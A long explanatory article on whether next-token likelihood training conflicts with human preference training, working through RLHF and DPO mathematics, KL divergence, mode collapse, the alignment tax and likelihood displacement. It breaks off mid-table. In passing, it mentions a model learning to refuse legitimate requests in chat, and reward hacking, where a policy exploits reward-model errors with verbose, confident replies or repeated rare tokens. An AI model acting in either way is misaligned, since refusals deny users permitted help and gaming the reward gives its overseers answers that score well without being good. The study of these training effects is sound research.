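# Next-token likelihood and human preference training: is there a real conflict?

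## What do next-token training and preference training each ask of a model?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Companies turn one into an assistant like ChatGPT or Claude in two broad phases. During pretraining, they adjust the network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web. During post-training, they adjust it further to follow instructions and give the kind of answer people want. Much of post-training draws on human preferences, which companies collect by having people read several answers to the same request and mark the ones they like better.

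Whether next-token training and preference training work against each other, as people often say, depends on what each phase optimises, and explaining that takes a little mathematics.

A base model is the network at the end of pretraining, before any training to act as an assistant. A preference-tuned model has had further training on example answers and on human (or human-like) preferences; papers variously call such models "aligned", "chat", "instruct" or "RLHF" models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows the difference with a half-finished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a preference-tuned model built on that same base, produced something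 that reads like a reply, naming Bush, giving the dates of his two terms and then stopping.

### Predicting the next token

Language models work in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same numbers also give the probability of any passage that already exists, by multiplication:

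P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

This product is the likelihood of the passage, and pretraining changes the network to raise the likelihood of the training text. In practice, engineers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Flipping the sign and averaging over the tokens gives the cross-entropy loss, so minimising this loss maximises the log-likelihood. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, and lower is better.

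Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually come next in a text. The likelihood is 1/64, the average loss (with natural logarithms) is about 1.39, and the perplexity is exactly 4. On average, the model did as well as one that spread its probability evenly over four candidates at every step. If the last probability falls from 1/8 to 1/64, the loss rises to about 2.08 and the perplexity doubles to 8. A model that becomes very sure of its own phrasing can therefore score much worse on text worded differently, even if it predicts only one token badly.

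Next-token loss on real writing never reaches zero, because people could nearly always have written something else. The best possible predictor gives each continuation a probability equal to how often people would write it, whether it is a good answer, a typo, spam or a popular falsehood. The loss does not measure whether a continuation is helpful.

### From predictor to assistant

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI laid out what became the classic recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a family of assistants, in three steps.

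Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) came first. The team trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by contractors. SFT uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. Lambert explains that the main change is the data, though engineers also mask the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict what users type. The first step of preference training is therefore next-token training on text that somebody chose.

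Prediction and preference diverged slightly even before any reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes over the examples. The model was overfitting after the first pass, as measured by its loss on held-out data, but further passes still improved both its reward-model scores and its ratings from people.

Next came the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and every ranking breaks down into pairs with a winner and a loser. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of a person preferring the winner depends only on the difference between the two scores:

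P(winner preferred) = σ(r_winner − r_loser)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the winner scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these values, so a reward is meaningful only relative to other rewards. Like next-token training, this is maximum-likelihood training, but the model predicts a person's judgment of a text instead of the text itself. These judgments are noisy; the labelers who supplied the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

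The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a name that people also use loosely for the whole pipeline. The model, now called the policy, writes its own answers to a fresh set of about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. A frozen copy of the starting model, here the SFT model, serves as the reference. The goal is to maximise

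E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(policy, reference)

where x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy has written, r is the reward model's score and E is the average over prompts and answers. The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the policy's answers become less likely under the reference than under the policy itself. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started, and a small one leaves more room to chase reward. (The best policy under this objective has an exact formula: it is the reference model reweighted towards high-reward answers.)

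Next-token training compares each token with the one a writer actually used. RLHF has a different goal and scores a whole answer, with no correct text to compare it with. A low score can push the model away from an answer it generated, whereas SFT can only provide examples to copy.

Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, so hard enough optimisation will produce answers that score well without being good. Lambert gives the examples of verbose, confident-sounding replies and repeated rare tokens. The penalty was not meant to preserve the model's skill at predicting web text, and it does not necessarily do so.

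Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in May 2023, has the same objective but trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

Training recipes have since added more stages. Lambert describes Tülu 3 as using about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. Later reasoning models use far more computing power for this last kind of training, which rewards correct answers rather than answers a person prefers. A comparison between a base model and its finished assistant may therefore mix the effects of several stages, and a drop in a score may not be due to preference training.

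### The two directions of KL divergence

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q over possible texts y, it is

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(y) × log[P(y) / Q(y)]

The average is over texts drawn from P, the distribution written first. Swapping the two distributions generally gives a different number, and much of the argument about preference training depends on which number someone means.

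Forward KL, KL(reference or data, policy), measures the extra loss from using the policy to predict text from the reference model or human writers. RLHF penalises reverse KL, KL(policy, reference), which measures how much less likely text generated by the policy is under the reference model than under the policy.

A model's cross-entropy loss on human text equals the text's entropy (its irreducible unpredictability) plus the forward KL from the text to the model. The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so if preference training raises the loss by 0.1 per token, the forward KL has also risen by 0.1 per token. Lambert derives the same identity for SFT, with example answers in place of web text.

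The two directions of KL divergence can give very different values. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B a probability of 1/2 each, and people slightly prefer A. After preference training, the policy gives A a probability of 0.999 and B a probability of 0.001. The reverse KL, which RLHF uses as its penalty, is then about 0.69, and it would hardly rise if B's probability fell to zero, because its maximum here is log 2. The forward KL is already about 2.76 and has no upper bound, so the policy is a poor predictor of text in which B appears half the time.

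The two measures are also computed on different text. The penalty covers only the policy's answers to prompts in the RLHF dataset. It does not directly measure how well the policy predicts a newspaper article or a forum thread, although Ouyang and colleagues tried a variant that mixed in ordinary next-token updates on pretraining text.

### The alignment tax

A loss of ability that comes from training a model to behave as people want is called an alignment tax. The term predates InstructGPT. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry, it was first recorded in a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who attributed the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The blog post *pop culture alignment research and taxes* gives the same lineage, with Christiano as the populariser. EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry gives the broad, original sense, which is the additional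 cost of making an AI aligned, compared with an unaligned one. It says Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax, getting people to pay it or reducing it.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on language models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. The worry was that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones. Their intervention was far milder than RLHF. They placed fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before the model's input, or trained the model to behave as if those conversations were there. In the section "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", they report that on two Python coding tests the prompt made the smaller models do worse, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters do better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, models of all sizes did slightly worse. This is decent evidence that asking a large model to act as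 an assistant need not weaken it much. It is only weak evidence about reinforcement learning, and Askell and colleagues themselves warned that more intensive interventions might reduce performance.

Ouyang and colleagues then applied the term "alignment tax" to RLHF, after their models scored worse on several public benchmarks. They argued that the tax matters because it gives people an incentive to use models that are less aligned but more capable. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who co-led that project, separates the performance tax, a drop in what the model can do, from the money and effort that alignment takes and from the delay before release. Leike argues that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can switch suppliers easily.

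Leike defines a performance tax relative to a particular capability and proposes measuring it by the extra computation an aligned model needs to match its base model's score. If the aligned model can match the base model only by always writing two answers and keeping the better one, the tax is 100%. Alignment can make a model worse at translation, for example, but better at following instructions. Users of InstructGPT mostly saw the improvement. Labelers preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

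### One picture, three claims

The popular view is roughly that pretraining produces a faithful predictor of human writing, and that preference training then switches the model's single objective from predicting text to pleasing human raters, at the expense of what it learned before.

The view that next-token training and preference training conflict has considerable support. Ouyang and colleagues called the language modelling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The formulas do reward different things, and the drops in benchmark scores were real. But this view treats three claims as one, though they need different kinds of evidence.

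1. The two objectives have different optima: the model that best predicts human text is not the model that best satisfies the RLHF objective. This is a question for mathematics, and no experiment is needed to settle it.
2. Preference training raises loss on human text. To test this, take a base model and its preference-tuned descendant, run both on the same held-out writing and compare the losses.
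3. Preference training lowers ability on tasks people care about. The evidence here is test scores, and the answer may well vary from task to task.

Two objectives can have different optima without training raising the loss on human text much, because a strong KL penalty and a short training run can keep the policy close to its starting point. Higher loss on human text does not guarantee lost ability either, since a model can become much worse at predicting forum posts, including their typos, and still solve as many programming problems as before. A model can also lose ability in practice while still predicting text as well as before, if it learns to refuse legitimate requests in a chat window but training does not change how it handles ordinary documents.

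## Do the two objectives contradict each other mathematically?

For a single prompt, the two objectives nearly always contradict each other, because the distribution that best predicts what people write differs from the one that best satisfies the RLHF objective. An exact formula gives how far apart the two distributions are. But a language model handles many kinds of text, and being optimal for one kind does not always prevent it from being optimal for another.

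### Reward without a penalty

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. The policy with the highest average reward answers C every time.

Average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities. Moving one percentage point from B to C adds 0.01 of reward whether C already has 20% or 98%, so average reward is highest when the top answer has all the probability. Log-likelihood is not linear. If people write A half the time, lowering A's probability from 2% to 1% increases the expected loss far more than lowering it from 50% to 49%, and lowering it to zero makes the expected loss infinite. The best predictor therefore matches the frequencies in the data.

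Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They distinguish it from reward hacking, where a policy exploits errors in the reward model, and from a failure to explore. Even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, the optimal policy would produce only the top-scoring text, or a mixture if several tie. Earlier experiments in translation, summarisation, story generation and other tasks had shown the symptoms, which are less fluent and less varied output.

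Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to keep a full distribution even for translation, though they grant that there is a case for treating collapse as harmless when someone just wants the best translation. The distribution's probabilities carry information about how uncertain the model is. The single most likely output is also often poor, so methods that draw on the whole distribution can do better.

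*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces collapse to the expected-reward objective itself. On this account, the KL penalty only opposes the collapse, and engineers must tune it carefully. The paper instead divides each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, so that the policy learns to choose outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

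### The optimum with a KL penalty

Written out for one prompt, the RLHF objective is

J = E[r(y)] − β × E[log(policy(y) / reference(y))]

where both averages are over the policy's own answers. To find the best policy, define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and rescaling so that the results sum to one:

target(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

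Z = Σ reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log target(y) − β log reference(y) + β log Z. If we substitute this into J, the reference terms cancel and leave

J = β log Z − β × KL(policy, target)

β log Z does not depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is exactly the target. In a real system, each prompt has its own target and its own Z.

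The formula also shows how much the reward can change. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of any two answers at the optimum:

log[target(y₁)/target(y₂)] = log[reference(y₁)/reference(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

Two answers with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference model, whatever the value of β. A difference in reward changes those odds exponentially. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³. In theory, a KL penalty this weak still prevents complete collapse, but it allows nearly all the probability to go to the highest-reward answers, which can make the model's answers less varied.

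### Preference training as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for the target as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence, and the target as the posterior. They call the prior the pretrained model, although in InstructGPT it was the SFT model.

The reading is easiest to follow when the reward is a log-probability. If r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that text y is inoffensive, and β is 1, then exp(r(y)) is that probability, and the target is the distribution of the model's texts given that they are inoffensive. Lowering β to 0.25 raises the evidence factor to the fourth power, which is equivalent to counting the same evidence four times.

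A yes-or-no requirement works similarly. Suppose a model curses in 10% of its texts and we want it never to curse. The posterior gives those texts a probability of zero and divides the probability of every other text by 0.9. The relative odds among clean texts don't change, and the loss on each clean text falls by about 0.1 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). But the loss on any text with curses becomes infinite.

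On this view, preference training updates what the model learned in pretraining rather than replacing it. The view also distinguishes choosing the wrong target from choosing a good target and approximating it badly. But Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it gives little guidance on settings such as β. A score fitted to pairwise comparisons is also not literally the log-probability of anything about a text, so calling it "evidence" is partly a matter of interpretation.

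### What the update costs in likelihood

How much worse does the optimal policy predict text drawn from the reference model? The answer is the forward KL from reference to target. Substituting the formula for the target gives

KL(reference, target) = log Z − E_ref[r(y)]/β

where E_ref is an average over the reference model's answers. Z is the average of exp(r(y)/β) under the reference, and the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The cost is therefore above zero unless every answer that the reference can produce has the same reward. Any reward that discriminates between answers makes the optimal policy a worse predictor of the reference model's text.

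In the three-answer example at β = 1, Z is 0.5 + 0.3e + 0.2e² ≈ 2.79, so log Z is about 1.03. The reference's average reward is 0.7, so the forward KL is about 0.33 nats. The table gives the optimum for this and three other values of β.

| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average reward | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
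| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.0008 | 0.027 | 0.972 | 1.97 | 1.47 | 3.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.000000005 | 0.00007 | 0.9999 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 11.39 |

While the policy stays near the reference, the two divergences are almost the same, so penalising one in effect penalises the other, but they differ once the policy moves further away. The reverse KL again cannot exceed a fixed limit, here −log 0.2 or 1.61 nats, while the forward KL has no upper limit. Lowering β from 0.25 to 0.1 raises the reverse KL, which RLHF penalises, by only 0.14 nats, but it raises the forward KL, which is the extra loss on the reference's text, by almost 8 nats.

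An obvious response is to penalise forward KL instead. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and GX-Chen and colleagues both derive the optimum for that case:

policy(y) = β × reference(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Here Λ is a number larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Low-scoring answers now lose probability much more slowly. At β = 0.25, A, B and C get about 0.06, 0.07 and 0.87. The forward KL is 1.19 nats instead of 3.62, and the average reward falls from 1.97 to 1.81. The policy loses much less likelihood than before, but it still loses some because it differs from the reference.

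All of these costs concern text drawn from the reference model. The reference is only an approximation of human writing, and the same algebra gives the change in loss on text that people actually wrote:

change in loss = log Z − E_human[r(y)]/β

This can be negative. Suppose people actually give answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the reference model gives C far too low a probability. The average reward of human answers is then 1.5, and at β = 1 the loss falls by about 0.47 nats because the reward corrects the reference model's mistake. Pretraining should leave few such large mistakes on ordinary web text, so preference training is more likely to increase the loss there. On narrower kinds of writing, such as careful answers by experts, it could plausibly improve prediction.

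### Both divergences during real training

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the two divergences in a real training run. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning until just before its validation score on the AIME 2024 competition problems began to fall. They then used this best checkpoint as the reference and continued training with penalties of β = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

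After 100 more steps, the runs with larger β had a far smaller reverse KL. Forward KL fell much more slowly and stayed disproportionately large. With β at 0.1 or below, the validation score eventually collapsed, even though the penalty was working as formally defined. At β = 1, the policy hardly moved from the reference, which prevented the collapse but stopped further improvement.

Huang and colleagues blame the "mode-seeking" nature of reverse KL, which lets a policy settle on a few of the reference's answers and drop the rest. Lambert describes reverse and forward KL in similar terms. But GX-Chen and colleagues show that the familiar contrast between mode-seeking reverse KL and mode-covering forward KL holds when a model is too inflexible to match its target. A flexible enough model will match a given target when either divergence is minimised, and whether the result is narrow depends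 mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities.

The exact optimum does not explain the measurements very well either. In the three-answer example, raising β from 0.25 to 1 cuts reverse KL by a factor of about 4.5 and forward KL by a factor of about 11, so forward KL falls faster rather than more slowly. A likely reason for the difference is that 100 steps of training do not bring a network to its optimum. The penalty is also estimated from the policy's own samples, so it rarely helps restore the probability of an answer that the policy has almost stopped producing.

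The penalty in the code may also differ from the one in the formula. For their main runs, Huang and colleagues used the estimator from GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the gradient of this term is a biased estimate of the objective's gradient. At the token level, this estimate resembles the gradient of forward KL, except that the samples come from the policy instead of the reference. The bias probably didn't cause the collapse, since Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in validation scores with another estimator.

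The experiment is good evidence that a tight limit on reverse KL can leave a large forward KL. It doesn't measure how much preference training worsens next-token prediction on web text, because it rewarded correct answers, the reference model had already been through reinforcement learning, and the task was mathematics.

### When RLHF is maximum likelihood

There is also a result that seems to dissolve the conflict altogether. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, write many kinds of fine-tuning as one problem, which is to find the policy that minimises

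KL(data, policy) + β × KL(policy, reference)

The first term measures fit to the data, and the second is the usual penalty. The data are example answers for SFT and comparisons for preference training, where fit means the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to people's choices. RLHF improves this fit through a reward model, and DPO improves it directly.

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes can end at the same policy. In the simplest version, they set β to 1 and replace the reference with a uniform distribution, which turns the penalty into a bonus for randomness.

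1. Any policy can double as a reward model, if we let the reward of an answer be the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.
2. Suppose the reward models available are exactly the ones that policies produce in this way. Fitting a reward model to the comparisons and fitting a policy to them are then the same problem, and they have the same solution.
3. Reinforcement learning now looks for the policy proportional to exp(reward). The reward is the logarithm of the fitted policy, so the exponential gives back that same policy.

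Using a reward model as an intermediate step does not change the solution. RLHF and DPO also have the same solution when a reference model is included, provided that the policies under consideration include the best possible ones.

The proofs assume that policies and reward models cover exactly the same functions and that training finds the true optimum. For simplicity, they also assume that this optimum is unique. They do not require the dataset to be large or to cover all possible answers.

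A related theorem concerns SPIN, a method that trains a model to prefer example answers to its own samples. In a simplified version of SPIN, the average update is the same as in SFT. The extra term involving the model's own samples averages to zero because the model's probabilities always sum to one.

For preference data, the "likelihood" in the paper's title is the likelihood of people's choices, as it is when engineers train a reward model. Only the difference between two rewards counts, so a policy could predict every comparison well while giving both answers a tiny probability. The paper therefore doesn't prove that RLHF and next-token training agree, but its theorem does establish that reinforcement learning need not introduce an aim that is absent from the preference data.

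Even if the two routes are equivalent in theory, the one through a reward model usually works better in practice, despite being less simple. Swamy and colleagues compared them by training Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. They used DPO as the optimiser throughout, so that only the training data differed. The offline version learned from the original human comparisons. The online version sampled 25 summaries for each post, ranked them with a reward model trained on those same comparisons, and learned from the best and the worst.

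The online version won more often when GPT-4o judged the summaries, and it also did better on the unified objective, which doesn't involve a judge. Its advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points in tests with different amounts of preference data. The advantage is odd because the reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons it learned from.

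Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of training examples by adding prompts barely improved the online results, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the optimisation easier. Staying closer to the reference doesn't seem to be the explanation either, since both versions used the same regulariser. They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple judge from limited data, and reinforcement learning then needs to search only the policies that are optimal for simple judges.

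They tested whether the online version would keep its advantage without this difference in difficulty. For two-word summaries, its lead shrank to at most about one percentage point. When the reward was word overlap with one particular human summary, which a judge can compute only by knowing that summary, it had no lead. They also found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as larger ones.

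The tests are well designed, but they cover one kind of task and fairly small models, and Swamy and colleagues describe their explanation only as the one with the least evidence against it. If it is right, reinforcement learning does better because it makes learning from limited data easier, not because it optimizes for something that maximum likelihood could not.

### A clash of targets

A sufficiently flexible model could also reach the RLHF optimum by next-token prediction alone if we could train it on samples from the target distribution in the closed-form solution. GX-Chen and colleagues note that ordinary maximum-likelihood training on those samples would minimise the forward KL from the target to the policy. Sampling exactly from the target is impractical, but some methods approximate it by generating many answers, keeping the high-scoring ones and running SFT on them.

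Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that RLHF works because it matches a target distribution. They say that reward maximisation degenerates without the KL term, whereas Generative Distributional Control, which matches a target distribution but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable with RLHF. Korbak (2024) extends this in *Aligning language models with human preferences* to the general claim that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching.

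The choice of loss function still matters in practice, as the summarisation experiments show, but the underlying conflict is between two target distributions. The target of pretraining is the distribution of human text, and the target of RLHF is the reference distribution reweighted by reward. Next-token training on text that people rarely write would also conflict with pretraining, even without a reward model. If the reward equalled β log[human(y)/reference(y)], plus any constant, the two objectives would not conflict, because the optimum of RLHF would be the distribution of human text.

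### The argument from separate contexts

Everything so far has compared two distributions over answers to the *same* prompt. But a language model has a different distribution for every context. One context may be the first half of a newspaper article, and another may be a chat request with special markers that don't occur on web pages. Pretraining on the article and RLHF on the chat apply to different distributions, so neither objective places any requirement on the distribution the other trains.

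If the two kinds of context never overlap, a large enough model can satisfy both targets by matching human writing in documents and the reward-weighted distribution in chats. In this case the RLHF objective doesn't constrain behaviour on documents, so it has many optimal models, and one of them is also the best predictor of documents. Any rise in loss on web text would then come from interference between tasks that share the same weights, not from a contradiction between the objectives.

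The model does not need a perfect signal of which kind of text it is processing. If it starts each document by assigning a 99% probability to ordinary writing and 1% to a chat, and updates these probabilities as the text continues, its total loss on an ordinary document is at most −log 0.99, about 0.01 nats, higher than that of a model that treats the document as ordinary writing from the start.

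Korbak and his colleagues give a practical example of one model with several distributions. They pretrained models to imitate internet text conditioned on a score for how well each piece fitted human preferences. Such a model can learn what both good and bad text look like, and can then be prompted to produce the good kind. Of the methods they compared for using preferences during pretraining, this one gave the best alignment and the most robustness to adversarial prompts.

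Interference does occur, however. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. SFT improved the new skill but substantially weakened old ones. Reinforcement learning reached similar performance on the new tasks with little loss elsewhere, even without a KL penalty. Learning to use tools doesn't logically require a model to get worse at unrelated tasks, so the damage from SFT looks like a side effect of how the weights changed.

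Forward KL from the original model, measured on the *new* task, predicted this forgetting best. In a small image-classification experiment, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, against 93% for reverse KL. For language models, forward KL explained 71%. The distribution that the model learned again mattered more than the algorithm. When Shenfeld and colleagues ran SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning, forgetting fell to the level seen with reinforcement learning. In the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimise the KL caused even less forgetting.

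*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser link, with a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and lost performance across its models, methods and datasets. A larger KL did not always mean more forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues leave open why a shift on one task harms another, but mention interference between internal representations and limited capacity as possibilities. Limited capacity would matter here because the argument from separate contexts assumes the model has room for both targets.

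Even a model with unlimited capacity cannot fully satisfy both objectives when they favour different distributions in the same context, because it can give each answer only one probability there. For example, a web page may contain a question followed by a stranger's reply, and a user may type the same question with nothing to mark it as a chat. Pretraining favours the replies that people actually post, including rude and mistaken ones, while preference training favours a helpful answer. Similarly, when a user pastes in half a story and asks for the rest, the most probable continuation may not be the one that raters like best.

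The three-answer example shows the size of such a conflict. Suppose the right distribution for a prompt is the reference distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) half the time and the optimum at β = 1 (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) the other half, and nothing in the context distinguishes the two cases. The single distribution with the highest expected log-likelihood is then the average of the two. In each case, its expected log-likelihood is about 0.08 nats lower than that of the right distribution, and only a clue in the context could reduce that gap.

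## Does preference training make the preferred answers more likely?

Preference training often makes the preferred answers less likely, so it can differ from next-token prediction even on texts that people marked as good. The model that gives these texts the highest likelihood also doesn't reliably write the best answers.

### Better answers at a higher loss

Answer quality can improve while likelihood falls even in SFT, which uses no comparisons. Extra passes over the example answers kept improving InstructGPT's human ratings even as the loss on held-out answers got worse. Ouyang and colleagues therefore picked the final SFT model by its reward-model score rather than its loss.

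A model can get worse at predicting good answers while getting better at writing them. Suppose a prompt has ten equally good answers, and a labeler is equally likely to write any of them. One model gives each good answer a probability of 5% and leaves 50% for bad ones. Its average loss on the labeler's answer is 3.0 nats. Another model gives 90% to a single good answer, 1% to each of the other nine and 1% to bad ones. Its average loss is higher, at about 4.2 nats, because nine times out of ten the labeler writes an answer that it gave only 1%. But 99% of the answers it writes are good, compared with half for the first model. Raters see only the answers a model writes, whereas the loss depends on the probability it gives to each answer a labeler might have written.

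This explanation is possible but untested. The observation does show that loss on held-out answers is a poor guide to when to stop SFT. But the extra passes presumably kept raising the likelihood of the training examples, so the observation isn't evidence that raising likelihood is harmful.

### A loss that depends only on the gap

In DPO, the separation between likelihood and preference is part of the loss function. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the closed-form optimum of the RLHF objective and solved it for the reward:

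r(y) = β log[policy(y)/reference(y)] + β log Z

Both answers to a prompt share the same β log Z, so this term cancels from the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry loss, leaving

loss = −log σ(β log[policy(w)/reference(w)] − β log[policy(l)/reference(l)])

Here w stands for the winning (preferred) answer and l for the losing (rejected) one. Rafailov and colleagues explained that, intuitively, the update raises the likelihood of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, giving more weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly.

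But for a given reference model, the loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.10, and β is 0.1. The loss starts at 0.693. If the preferred answer falls to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.005, the preferred answer is half as likely as before but ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss drops to 0.585. The loss would be the same if the preferred answer had risen to 0.20 and the rejected one had fallen to 0.02. When both fall, the two answers lose a total of 0.145 in probability to other answers, and the loss for this pair doesn't depend on which answers gain it.

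It may also be right for a preferred answer to become less likely, because it was compared with only one alternative and there may be better answers. In the earlier three-answer example, people would usually prefer B to A, but at β = 0.25 the exact RLHF optimum reduces B's probability from 0.3 to 0.027 because C is better still.

*From r to Q∗* (2024) gives a more general reason to expect the likelihood of preferred answers to fall. Averaged over the reference model's answers, log[policy(y)/reference(y)] equals minus the forward KL from the reference to the policy, which is zero at the start of training and makes the average negative once the policy has moved. Engineers often create the reference model by running SFT on the preferred answers. The model's answers then resemble the preferred ones, so the average likelihood of the preferred answers should fall as DPO proceeds. In the paper's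 test with Pythia 2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts, DPO after SFT lowered the likelihood of both preferred and rejected summaries relative to the reference. Without SFT, the likelihood of the preferred summaries stayed above its starting value. The argument is exact only if the reference reproduces the distribution of preferred answers, which SFT does roughly.

### How one training step lowers both answers

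Training changes weights that both answers share, so a step that pushes one answer down can take the other with it. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement. Let g_w be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability, which is the direction in which changing the weights raises it fastest, and let g_l be the same for the rejected answer. After one small DPO step, the log-probabilities change by approximately

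preferred: C × (‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

rejected: C × (g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

where C is a positive number and the inner product g_w·g_l measures how far the two directions overlap. If the squared lengths are 1 for the preferred answer and 4 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 1.5, the preferred answer changes by −0.5C and the rejected one by −2.5C. The gap has grown by 2C, as DPO intends, but both answers are less likely. With the lengths swapped, both would become more likely, which is a problem if the rejected answer is dangerous. Yuan and colleagues often found the rejected answer's gradient to be the longer one, so that both answers fell.

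The overlap grows when the answers share many tokens. Yuan and colleagues analysed two answers that differ by one token in the middle. In their simplified model, a DPO step doesn't change the probability of the preferred answer's tokens before the difference, raises the probability of the differing token, and lowers the probability of the shared tokens after it. They then trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the two answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the correct one became more likely. When both continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the correct answer became less likely, and its likelihood fell further when the shared ending was longer.

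*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes another mechanism, the squeezing effect. A model turns scores into probabilities that must sum to one, and pushing down an unlikely token raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, a gradient step of size 1 on the scores that pushes down the last token changes the probabilities to about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The most likely token gains probability, and the two middle tokens lose it although nothing in the data counted against them. Pushing up a preferred token in the same context can cancel this side effect, but once two answers have diverged, their tokens appear in different contexts.

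The effect is stronger when the rejected answer is already unlikely, and rejected answers become less likely as DPO training goes on. *SPS* (2026) derives the same sharpening for reinforcement learning when an update lowers the probability of an answer that the policy rarely gives.

### Where the lost probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the probability of preferred answers. They consider it benign if the lost probability goes to answers that are just as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

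To see how simple a setting could produce the effect, they asked models to say in a single token whether they agreed with a statement. They ran SFT on the preferred tokens and then DPO on one prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. "Variants" differ only in capitalisation or a leading space.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
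|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of Yes |
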